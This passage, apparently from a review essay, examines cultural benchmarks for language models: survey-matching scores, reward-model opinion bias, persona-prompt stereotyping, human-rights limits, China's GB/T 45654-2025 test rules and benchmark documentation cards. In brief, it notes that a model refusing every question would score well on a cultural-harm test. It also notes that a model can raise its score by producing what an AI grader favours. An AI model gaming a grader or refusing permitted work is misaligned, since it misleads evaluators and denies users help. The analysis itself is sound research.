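|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 42.8 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 45.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 68.3 | 67.5 |

The distinctiveness score is the average, over all cultures, of the result that a culture's own adapter gets on that culture's test divided by the best result any adapter gets on it. The measure is flawed because ten identical adapters would get a perfect score of 1 despite having no distinct culture. Llama's rise is still credible because a comparison of the adapters' ranks also shows more of them doing best on their own culture. The gains for Gemma and Qwen are too small to support a conclusion. Also adding Wikipedia articles brought the score back to 0.76 for Llama and below the survey-only level for the other two, so more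 description does not always raise the score.

### Rewards and selection

Ziaei also trained Qwen 3.5 9B with two rewards based on the survey answers. Rewarding the model for matching each respondent's exact answer changed almost nothing, perhaps because similar people give different answers, which makes the signal too noisy to learn from.

The other reward was meant to reflect the whole distribution. Each answer's reward was the share of people in that country who had chosen it, the same rule KorNAT uses for scoring. Accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 percent and the Wasserstein distance fell from 1.01 to 0.84, but dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21. This rule always gives the most popular answer the highest score, so using it as a reward removes the variety in the answers.

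Choosing a model by its benchmark score can have a similar effect without any training. A company choosing among Ziaei's 16 models by accuracy would take the survey-trained Tulu, whose answers have half the spread of people's answers. If it chose by Wasserstein distance, it would take the raw Llama, whose answers vary more than people's do. If it chose by dispersion retention, it would take Gemini 2.5 Pro, which keeps 87 percent of the human spread but gets only 43 percent of the answers right. The measure therefore determines which kind of error users encounter. Release notes and model documentation would be the place to check how often developers choose models this way.

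Most reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and may pick up opinions in the process. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven open reward models, mostly with data from 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into a distribution and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

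How closely the reward models fitted a group depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups from best to worst fit was much the same for all seven, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Telling a model which group to represent changed the fit little, and mostly for the worse. The models' results on stereotypes differed. On BBQ, the Beaver model never gave its highest score to "unknown", which is the correct answer when the text doesn't identify the person.

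The study shows that reward models consistently favour some groups, but it did not train a language model with any of them. How much these opinions affect what chatbot users see remains to be measured. Elle argues that reward models which rank answers identically produce the same result in training, but two reward models can favour the same groups and still rank many answers differently. Earlier work that Ziaei cites found that language models tuned on human feedback lean to the left of American demographic groups, which one would not predict from a reward model closest to the less educated South.

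If the general reward model favours the wrong people, developers could train a separate one for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using people's ratings of chatbot answers. It excludes the United States and the United Kingdom on the grounds that they represent majority opinion.

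Their method starts from a general reward model and concentrates on pairs of answers that the model ranks differently from a country's annotators. It gives each pair a weight, w = min(exp((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1), where r₊ is the general model's reward for the answer the annotators preferred, r₋ is its reward for the one they rejected, and β controls how fast the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair where the general model scores the rejected answer 2 points higher counts e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as much as a pair where it scores both answers equally. They reason that a mild disagreement is probably a real cultural difference, whereas a strong one may be a mistake or an extreme view.

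Agreement with annotators, which would be 50 percent by chance, rose only modestly. For one of the two starting models, the average went from 58.6 to 63.4 percent, but ordinary training on each country's data had already reached 62.1. For the other, a newer and larger model, it went from 62.6 to 63.0.

The weighting also limits how far a country's preferences can depart from the general model's. On the pairs where the general model had disagreed with the annotators, the best version of the smaller model agreed with the annotators only 28.7 percent of the time. Oh and colleagues say that the general model is not necessarily right, but they regard the low figure as a safeguard, since a high one might mean that a model had learned extreme views. Training only on the disagreements, without weights, raised the figure to 63.0 percent but cut overall agreement to 46.9 percent. Still, if most Chileans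 firmly rejected an answer that the general model preferred, the method would give their ratings less weight for that reason. Oh and colleagues also warn that using countries as units can hide minorities within them. All their data are in English, including the ratings from Chile and Mexico.

### Persona prompts

A persona prompt needs no training, so it is the easiest way to steer a model and probably the most common. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested its effect at the level of individuals. They took 1,000 profiles from WorldValuesBench, each giving a person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, and asked seven models 55 survey questions with and without the profile.

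The researchers measured how well the model matched each person by correlating its answers with that person's own. They measured homogenization by counting how often the model's answers were closer than the person's to the median answers of the person's demographic group. Replacing the model with a random member of the same group gives about 50 percent, because either of two members is equally likely to be closer to the median.

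The researchers also gave the model a conversation about careers or investments instead of a profile. An AI system wrote each conversation to suit the person. The table averages the results for the two topics.

| Model | Match, no information | Match, profile | Match, conversation | Homogenization, profile (%) | Homogenization, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
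| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2 | 71.7 |

The profile improved the match for five of the seven models. For those five, homogenization was higher on all six traits than when the researchers shuffled people between groups 10,000 times. The models were therefore moving toward the particular group named in the profile, not just toward a general middle.

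Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, which describes the output fairly but is a little harsh as a criticism. Someone who knew only six facts about a stranger would also do best to guess the group's typical answers, and would score close to 100 percent on homogenization. The better match had to come from information about the group, and the high rates show that it did. This defense is weaker for Qwen 2.5 7B, because the profile moved its answers toward the group's and made the match worse.

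Conversations reduced homogenization in every model, and 80 real conversations gave a similar result for three of the four models tested. Zhong and colleagues conclude that personal history preserves individuality better than labels do, but the match figures cast doubt on this. For four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, answers given after a conversation fitted the person less well than answers given with no information. Answers can move away from the group's median without getting closer to the individual's views, and a conversation about investments may contain few clues to what someone thinks about religion.

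When given a profile, six of the seven models showed less variety within groups, and five showed larger differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same exaggeration in four other models, using data on American social attitudes and on values from 63 countries. The paper measured how much of the variation in people's and models' answers a trait explains (η² = between-group variation / total variation). Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in the models' answers. For most models, the typical gap between groups was two to four times too large.

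A model that gives every person their group's most common answer can make people within each group too alike and the groups too different from each other. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, equally large group agree with a statement. The model will have everyone in the first group agree and nobody in the second. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100, and the variety within each group disappears. The share of variation explained by group membership rises from 4 percent to 100 percent. Half of the whole population still agrees, so the error would not show up in the national total.

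Giving everyone in a group the majority answer can widen the gap between two groups, but it removes the gap if both have the same majority. A model did this for 11 countries at once on the question about wife-beating. Models are most likely to exaggerate a gap where they associate an opinion with an identity, as they apparently do with politics and banks.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a simple table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the cross-national questions, the table was right about 39 percent of the time and the best model about 28 percent. The table is a demanding baseline because the researchers fitted it to real survey data that the models had not been given, but it is the relevant one for anyone who already has a survey and is thinking of replacing the next one with a model. Asking a model for percentages instead of a single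 answer brought the overall totals much closer to the human ones, but demographic traits still explained too much of the variation in answers.

Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Zhong and colleagues found that the larger model homogenized more in both the Llama and Qwen families. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the role of demographics more than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

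### The case for steering

An unsteered model also favours a group, because its defaults lean toward Western answers. Without a profile, Llama 3.1 70B matched individuals with a correlation of only 0.336, and six facts about each person raised this to 0.605. If the default fits a user badly, a typical answer from her group may be an improvement, even if it differs from her own.

More information about each person can also help. Ziaei cites a study by Park and colleagues in which AI agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Such interviews are too expensive for most uses, but the result suggests that much of the flattening comes from thin descriptions rather than a fixed limit of the models.

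Steering also looks better when the aim is to avoid insults, because a chatbot can do that without reproducing the spread of a group's opinions. In the doctoral thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Banerjee (2025) reports that training on pairs of better and worse answers made a Llama model less likely to give culturally harmful ones. The test covers 12 main cultures, with a list of areas that could lead to harm in each.

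The meaning of that improvement depends on who defined harm, because the test can detect harm only in the areas listed as sensitive. The thesis's appendix also contains prompts for expanding the set of test questions, grading the answers and generating the preference data, so language models evidently helped write the test, mark it and produce the training material. If all three share the same idea of an acceptable answer, a model can improve its score by learning to produce the kind of answers the grader scores highly. A model that refused every question would also score well, so Banerjee includes a separate test of usefulness and excessive caution.

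The most convincing check would be for people from each culture, including those who disagree with its majority, to grade answers from before and after training without knowing which are which. An answer that one person finds disrespectful can seem to another like honest criticism of a custom, so a model trained to avoid disrespect may also stop offering such criticism.

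## Who can be harmed, and how strong the evidence is

*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025), a review of 20 papers, reports that the work behind Banerjee's test of disrespectful answers uses "cultural harm" for outputs that misrepresent a group's values or identity. That definition covers stereotypes and insults but leaves out people whom a model serves badly without misrepresenting them. Here the term means any loss that people suffer because a system misrepresents their culture, ignores it or works worse for them than for others. The loss may be an insult, bad medical advice or a missed job offer.

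A benchmark contributes to such harm only through the models that developers train on it or choose by its score.

### Four routes from a benchmark to a person

A model can give users a stereotype as its own answer. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) found that two models, Llama-3 and BLOOM, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. A benchmark that scores models on how well they match a country's views would count this answer as correct if most people there agreed with it. A man who asked a chatbot about his infertility could then be told that he is not a real man.

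A model's answers can leave out groups that nobody tests for. Bhandari describes a study of African traditional medicine, covering more than 130 country-remedy pairs, in which medical models defaulted to Western treatments and omitted local ones. A medical exam that never mentions those remedies does not reward a model for knowing about them. The omission matters even if a remedy does not work, because a patient who already takes it may need to know whether it is safe to take with a prescribed drug.

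Minorities within a country can get worse service even when the national score looks fine. Bhandari's example is voice search on televisions in Southeast Asia, which handles regional dialects poorly, so people give up on it and type. If most of the speakers in a test use the standard dialect, the average will hide the problem. Bhandari gives no figures for the example.

The remaining route to harm is false assurance, where someone takes a good score as proof that a model is safe. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROSS, a test for models that read images as well as text. In one question, a user shows a picture of wine glasses and asks where to buy them for a colleague's housewarming in Iran. A safe answer points out that alcohol is illegal there.

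Pangea-7B, a model trained on material from many cultures, does very well on CVQA, a set of questions about pictures from different countries. It scored zero on all four measures in one part of CROSS, but other models of its size scored only 0 to 3 percent there, so the zero is little evidence of a problem specific to Pangea. On the larger part, it recognised the relevant norm in 7.7 percent of the English questions, compared with 9.1 percent for a general model of the same size, so its cultural training gave it no visible advantage.

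CROSS can also give false assurance. When asked in local languages, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised the local norm in only 6.3 percent of cases but complied with it 40.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues checked by hand and found that such models had failed to recognise the pictures. A model can therefore comply by accident, for example by not recommending a wine glass because it failed to recognise it.

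A test can also miss bias by varying the wrong feature. In a hiring study that Bhandari summarises, language models scored interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 British job seekers. Changing the names to suggest a different caste or religion did not trigger bias, so a test that only swapped names would have found none. Yet the Indian candidates got lower scores, which the study attributes to their style of speech. The two groups gave different interviews, however, so part of the gap could reflect what they said.

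### When the majority is intolerant

The World Values Survey's questions about homosexuality and abortion show the problem. Suppose 80 percent of a country's respondents rate homosexuality 1 (never justifiable) and 20 percent rate it 10 (always justifiable). On the Wasserstein-based alignment score described earlier, a model that always answers 1 scores 0.8 and a model that always answers 10 scores 0.2. A model that reproduces the human spread scores a perfect 1, but four in five users would receive the answer that homosexuality is never justifiable, so a better scoring formula does not solve the problem.

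Real differences in attitudes between countries can be large. Zhou and colleagues report that 91 percent of New Zealanders said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan.

There is a serious case for models to reflect what a population thinks, because otherwise a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, decide moral questions for everyone. Their models lean Western by default, and users notice. One Arabic dataset in Bhandari's review includes the example of a model that suggests drinking alcohol after prayer, and the dataset's makers argue that such answers make users trust a model less. Appeals to universal rights also often rest on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, when the UN had 58 members and much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule.

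The best argument for treating rights as a minimum standard is that a population includes the people its majority would wrong. A gay man in the imaginary country above belongs to its culture as much as his neighbours do, but a score based on matching the population gives his view almost no weight when he asks for help. The standard is also less Western than its origins suggest, since Southeast Asian, Arab and African states have written their own charters affirming dignity and equality.

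I find the case for a floor stronger when a model gives advice, but it settles less than its supporters may hope.

The declaration mentions neither homosexuality nor abortion, so people who accept it still disagree about both. It is much clearer on wife-beating, because it gives everyone a right to security of person.

The wife-beating question in the previous section needs one answer in a simulated opinion poll and another in advice to a user. Much of the conflict over rights goes away once a benchmark separates describing a view from endorsing it. A gay teenager who asks whether something is wrong with him needs advice, not a survey result. A questionnaire that only has the model pick an option does not separate these two tasks. Developers could score predictions of survey results for accuracy and require advice to respect basic rights.

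CROSS gives models credit for complying with local norms, which keeps the buyer of the wine glasses out of legal trouble. But its norms also include dress codes, so it could reward a model for telling a woman to follow one she objects to. The model could instead explain the dress code and the risk of breaking it, and leave the choice to her.

### Western values and rights violations

Zhou and colleagues looked for a trade-off between reducing Western bias and respecting human rights. They gave five older models questions from the World Values Survey and measured how closely the answers matched those of people in each country. They then used three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) to judge whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judges classified it as one.

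In the table, "Western lean" is the rank correlation between a country's closeness to the model and whether the country is Western. The other columns give the percentage of answers that violated each document.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
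| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. That matches their gap to GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, the most Western-leaning model, had almost the same rate as Qwen under that document and the highest rate under the Southeast Asian charter. GPT-4 did best everywhere, perhaps because it was a more capable model with more safety training. These figures are therefore poor evidence of a general trade-off between being less Western and respecting human rights.

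The judging also raises doubts. The judges disagreed with the human labels on about 9 percent of 150 checked answers, and three of the five models helped grade themselves. The judges also confused describing a violation with endorsing it. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. That answer would be accurate in many countries, and a model trained to avoid such answers could learn to hide abuses.

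### Norms for everyone and norms for some

*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 21 models can tell which norms bind everyone and which belong to one culture. It has 975 universal norms, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 culture-specific ones from 49 countries, such as not sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. It defines three errors: inflation is treating a local norm as binding on everyone, deflation is treating a universal norm as local, and displacement is assigning a norm to the wrong culture.

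Liang and colleagues take the position that certain protections apply regardless of local custom, and acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions dispute this. Their list of universal norms is harder to defend than the principle. Only 176 of the norms come from human rights documents, while 647 come from existing safety and ethics benchmarks, including Social Chemistry 101, which drew its norms from Reddit. At least two of three annotators had to confirm each label, which helps, but agreement among three people is weak support for a norm meant to apply everywhere.

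The most common error depended on the format. When models labelled each norm as universal or specific, inflation stayed below 8 percent, but deflation ranged from 0.2 percent to 70 percent, with GPT-4.1 the worst. When models judged one country at a time, deflation fell to almost zero and inflation reached 33 percent. Some of the answers counted as inflation may be correct, because a model is marked wrong for tying a norm to any country but the listed one, and leaving chopsticks upright is bad manners in Japan as well as in China.

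The last task is closer to ordinary use. GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 plausible statements, each containing one of the three errors, the models assessed them, and GPT-5.5 graded the replies. A reply counted as harmful if it accepted the error or added further wrong guidance. The share of harmful replies ranged from 29.0 percent for o3-mini to 51.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, excluding one model that mostly refused.

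Six models labelled at least 97 percent of norms correctly, yet each still gave harmful replies to 40 to 42 percent of the statements. GPT-4.1 was the worst at labelling but gave harmful replies slightly less often, at 38.3 percent. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two tasks was only 0.09, so a buyer could learn almost nothing about a model's replies from its labelling score.

However, "harmful" is a strong word for some of these replies. Displacement, such as crediting a table manner to a neighbouring country, accounts for 41 percent of the statements, while deflation, the more serious error, accounts for 17 percent. Even deflation depends heavily on wording, since "Swedes consider torture wrong" is true but "only Swedes need to consider torture wrong" is false. Liang and colleagues also removed local norms that overlapped with universal ones to keep the two lists separate.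 This makes the labels cleaner but probably excludes many disputes in which a custom conflicts with a right.

### Value tests set by a government

A government can also decide what counts as a correct answer. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

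It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health. None of these nine names sexual orientation, though the last covers other kinds of discrimination. The rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable advice in sensitive fields.

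The main text requires at least 90 percent of sampled outputs to be free of all 31 risks. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. Providers must also work to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", which nearly makes the majority view a measure of accuracy.

An appendix marked "for reference" describes the tests:

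| Question bank | Minimum size | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90 percent of outputs free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5 percent refused |

The first question bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, customs, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything sensitive. But the standard does not require an answer to present more than one view. It sets the categories, but providers write the questions and the criteria for judging the answers.

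The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to optimise a model and then retest it. The 90 percent test draws on a bank with a different name, but no clause requires the two banks to contain different questions, so a provider could train a model on the same questions used to test it.

Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that China's internet regulator would itself test models on political topics and President Xi Jinping, and that popular chatbots declined questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The article predates the standard, which names neither Xi nor the protests.

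The standard is open to objection because several of its core-values risks protect the state, not simply because a state wrote it. States also wrote the human rights declarations, but the Universal Declaration protects individuals, including from their own government. People who criticise the government stand to lose most if a test treats criticism as harm to the national image. Bhandari describes an Arabic safety dataset that instead assesses answers from both a government's and an opposition's viewpoint.

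### Harm in outputs and harm in people

Researchers who study cultural bias are often unclear about whom it affects. Of the 20 papers from 2025 that Bhandari reviewed, 60 percent described the people directly affected only vaguely or didn't identify them at all. Seventy percent mentioned harm in general terms, but only 35 percent gave specific examples, and 80 percent were vague about how the harm would change people's use of a system.

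The sample behind these percentages is so small that each paper moves a figure by five points. Bhandari selected papers for relevance until there were enough to analyse, and reports no second coder, so another reader might classify some differently. Naming the people affected also does not establish that they were harmed. One paper clearly names the 700 million speakers of Southeast Asian languages, but does not show that any of them came to harm.

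The evidence that models produce stereotyped, ignorant or intolerant outputs is good, because many studies using different methods have found such outputs. The evidence of harm to users is much weaker. None of these studies followed people who received a bad answer to see how it affected them. Qiu and colleagues did have experts rate 100 responses, but only to check GPT-4o's grading.

Harm to real people is sometimes discovered without a study. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that Google Photos labelled Black users as apes, and that Google switched off its recognition of primates after years of failed repairs. The case shows that a product can demean its users, though it involved image recognition and no cultural benchmark.

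None of these studies traces a harm to a benchmark. The training experiments in the previous section come closest, since they show that training on survey data can make a model's answers less varied or move them away from the views of groups outside the training set. But they don't show that these changes in the answers harmed anyone. For commercial models, outsiders usually can't even link the answers to a benchmark, because they rarely know which benchmarks a developer trained on or used to choose which version to release.

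Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers mostly patch finished models instead of asking how a behaviour developed. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. A benchmark based on the race and gender of the people in the images would have recorded an improvement, although the model still associated "CEO" with white men.

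Methods for tracing a behaviour to its training data give different results depending on whether researchers reshuffle the data and retrain or examine one particular run. Data used late in training has more influence, and developers usually add survey answers and preference data near the end. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the benchmark's data and one without, and have people from the affected groups use them for real tasks without knowing which was which.

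## What benchmark authors should disclose

Many of the faults described so far mislead only people who don't know about them. A buyer who knows that KorNAT's highest attainable score is 0.450 will not mistake 0.331 for a failing grade, and one who knows that nine students wrote the Portuguese questions will not treat them as representative of the country. Outsiders can seldom work out such facts from the data, so benchmark authors have to disclose them in a limits statement, the part of the documentation where they explain what the scores do not show and what nobody should use the benchmark for.

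### From data statements to model cards

Researchers were asking for standard documentation well before chatbots became common. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe a language dataset, particularly the people it represents. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, which give a model's intended uses and its performance for different demographic groups. Timnit Gebru and colleagues developed datasheets for datasets, which are questionnaires about a dataset's origin, contents and uses.

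These formats treat evaluation as a side issue, as Bordes, Ross and colleagues point out in *Eval Factsheets* (2025). A model card can report a score on BBQ, but it has no set place to explain that BBQ tests for biases found in the United States. A datasheet can describe the people who answered a survey, but not the formula that turns their answers into a score. One datasheet would therefore fit all three versions of KorNAT, although they rank the same models quite differently.

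### Five formats for evaluations

At least five newer formats document evaluations, and their names are easy to confuse. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a card for the benchmark itself. Eval Factsheets describe an evaluation's method. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that collects one model's results on many benchmarks. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that links each published score to information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) proposes Fairness Cards to accompany a claim that a model is fair.

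| Format | What it documents | What authors must fill in | What a cultural test would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | A benchmark, including its metrics and processing steps | No fixed minimum; the template suggests 30 fields | The proxy for culture, the groups left out, the annotators' backgrounds |
| Eval Factsheets | An evaluation method | Some of 27 questions, chiefly those needed to repeat the test | Whose answers count as correct, and how far people disagreed |
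| EvalCards | One model's results | Languages tested, benchmarks, metrics, prompting, safety tests, outside risk assessments | Almost everything about how each benchmark was made |
| Evaluation Cards | Scores linked to benchmarks, runs and models | No fixed minimum; software fills most fields from existing sources | Whose culture the score concerns |
| Fairness Cards | A claim about a model's fairness | Eight fields | How the answer key was made |

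BenchmarkCards have separate fields for limitations and for out-of-scope uses, which the template defines as applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark. A cultural benchmark needs both, but a field does not guarantee a useful entry. In the sample card for BBQ, the limitations entry is useful because it states that the test covers only certain biases and US English. The entry for out-of-scope uses, however, is "Deploying models without addressing biases". That is bad practice with any benchmark, and a company in Dhaka could heed the warning and still choose its chatbot by a BBQ score. The entry for annotation, "Crowdsourced validation", does not describe the crowdworkers. Sokol and colleagues invite authors to record the demographics they considered and how they resolved disagreements, but the invitation is in the paper's text about risks, not in the template, so authors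 can easily miss it.

To test the format, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini draft 100 cards from published papers. They then interviewed ten benchmark users, eight of them doctoral students or postdocs, and asked the benchmarks' authors to check the drafts. Most users expected the cards to help them choose and understand benchmarks. More than half asked for sample data, which the template lacks. A sample question would be especially useful for a cultural benchmark, since anyone who saw the question about what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving would spot the problem at once. Of the 25 authors who replied, 10 said their card was correct or needed only minor changes. This is decent evidence that people like the cards, but the researchers did not test whether the cards help anyone pick a better benchmark.

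Eval Factsheets cover in more depth whether a test can be trusted, including how the authors validated the measurement, whether scores stay stable across rewording and repeated runs, and how well human or model judges agree. One suggested entry for known limitations is that performance varies by 5 percent with prompt formatting, which is far more useful than saying that results may vary. The format is weaker on where correct answers come from. The sample factsheet for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gives the source of its labels only as "Human annotated". It lists a bias toward Western contexts as a limitation but does not show whose labels or photographs are missing.

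EvalCards are useful mainly for what they reveal about languages. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. The release post for Qwen3 listed 119 languages covered in training but did not make clear which had been tested. The researchers counted 63 tested languages by going through the benchmarks it cited. Google's documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 likewise listed the languages the model was trained to work in, but not whether it had been evaluated in them. Even a list of tested languages does not show which cultures a test covered. A good score in Spanish may come from questions about Spain, Mexico or, after translation, the United States.

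Only the Fairness Card explicitly covers perspective, with a mandatory field for which harms are in scope and whose perspective defines them. Other mandatory fields cover the groups tested (including combinations of two traits), the wording of prompts, the treatment of refusals, and the people or models that did the scoring.

Vladimirova and colleagues support the demand for prompt details with an experiment. They had a small Qwen model write 3,200 texts of four kinds about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and measured how often stereotyped keywords appeared. For the worst-affected group, the rate was 4 percent in personnel memos, 6.5 percent in descriptions of job applicants, 13 percent in notes on workplace incidents and 23 percent in stories. An auditor with a 5 percent threshold would clear the model after testing memos but flag it after testing stories. Both verdicts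 would be correct for the texts tested, but readers could not interpret either without knowing which kind of text the auditor had used.

A Fairness Card, however, describes a model test for which someone has already decided what counts as correct. For a cultural benchmark, that decision is the main thing to document.

### The fields a cultural benchmark needs

The earlier problems suggest what to add. The table pairs each proposed field with a case in which a reader would have needed it.

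| Field | What to disclose | A case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and proxy | The culture or group, and the stand-in used to identify its members | An "Arabic" benchmark can combine Egypt and Morocco |
| Groups absent | Groups with no data, or too little for a separate score | The volunteers who checked CuRSE-Bench's East Asian prompts included nobody from Japan |
| Annotators and authors | Number, background, recruitment and pay; the authors' own backgrounds | Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote the Portuguese questions |
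| Disagreement | How the authors merged answers, how often people disagreed, and what the authors discarded | CulturalBench drops a question if no option gets four of five votes |
| Date and language | When people answered, in which language, and who checked translations | An Icelandic test offers the bird as a translation of Turkey |
| Scoring rule | The formula, the highest attainable score, and the score for always giving the same answer | KorNAT's original rule favours the majority answer |
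| Reliability checks | The spread over runs, wordings and option orders; refusals by question and language | A neutral option removed GPT-4o's apparent preference for some nationalities |
| Supported conclusions | The comparisons that the data can bear | Japan, India and Spain are effectively tied in one ranking |
| Unsupported conclusions | The misreadings that users are most likely to make | Culturally sensitive MMLU questions in Yoruba mostly test knowledge of the West |
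| Prohibited uses | Uses likely to cause harm, with the reason | A model trained on majority answers gives them to the minority too |

Authors who are short of time should first document the annotators, the disagreements and the absent groups, because nobody can recover discarded questions once the authors have deleted them, or ask annotators where they grew up once the project has lost touch with them. Other researchers can still read the scoring code, or rerun the test with reworded prompts to work out its noise-to-signal ratio.

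Authors should disclose what they paid annotators because pay affects who takes part and how long they think about each question. The same fee may be a good day's wage in one country and not worth the trouble in another, so paying everyone the same can recruit quite different people. Authors should also take care with personal details, because in a small community the ages, towns and religions of five annotators could be enough to identify them. Vladimirova and colleagues have a workable answer to a similar problem, which is to let authors withhold figures for very small groups if they explain what they withheld and how this limits the results.

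Benchmark authors should include a positionality statement, which describes their backgrounds and how these may have shaped the data. Readers learn little from a list of nationalities alone. Suppose three secular researchers write a benchmark about family life and drop the questions on prayer because they find them repetitive. A statement that connects their secularism to the dropped questions would let a religious reader judge what the benchmark may have lost.

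The entry on unsupported conclusions is the easiest to fill with vague statements. "This benchmark may not represent all cultures" is true of every benchmark and would not change anyone's mind. In the earlier example of northerners and southerners who disagree about refusing food, a company with customers in the south could act on an entry such as "A model can score well on the national answer key and still give most southerners the wrong answer."

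### Claiming localization instead of competence

Narrower claims are much easier for benchmark authors to document. This is one advantage of localization, which focuses on one application and one audience, and which Zhou and colleagues recommend over cultural competence.

Zhou and colleagues describe competence as a demanding goal. A competent system would have to adapt its responses to different people, but only when they welcome it. Some users, for example, want software to understand their dialect but not to speak it back to them. A benchmark that rewarded every adaptation would count the imitation as a success. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish competence from coverage, which involves a trade-off between including many cultures and representing any of them in depth. If a card states only "45 countries", readers can see how many cultures the benchmark includes, but not how deeply it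 covers them or whether it tests competence.

Developers were localizing software long before machine translation was any good. A website that offers its pages in "Spanish" rarely lets visitors choose a dialect. Zhou and colleagues call the choice of dialect both practical and ideological, and they want people to make it openly. A localized benchmark might support the claim that a shopping assistant avoids food forbidden by a customer's religion, or that an image generator draws the local currency. Users can tell when such a claim is false, but it is hard to say what would refute the claim that a model is competent in Indonesian culture.

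Even when their claim is narrow, benchmark authors have to decide whose perspective counts. People of the same religion often keep different dietary rules, so the shopping test's documentation would still have to state whose rules the test used.

### OpenAI's caveats for IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) shows that a developer's announcement can state limits on comparison clearly. IndQA tests models on Indian culture and everyday life with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI worked with 261 experts, who wrote and reviewed the questions. For each question, they listed what a good answer should include or avoid and weighted each item. A model checks each answer against the list, and the answer's score is the share of available points it earns.

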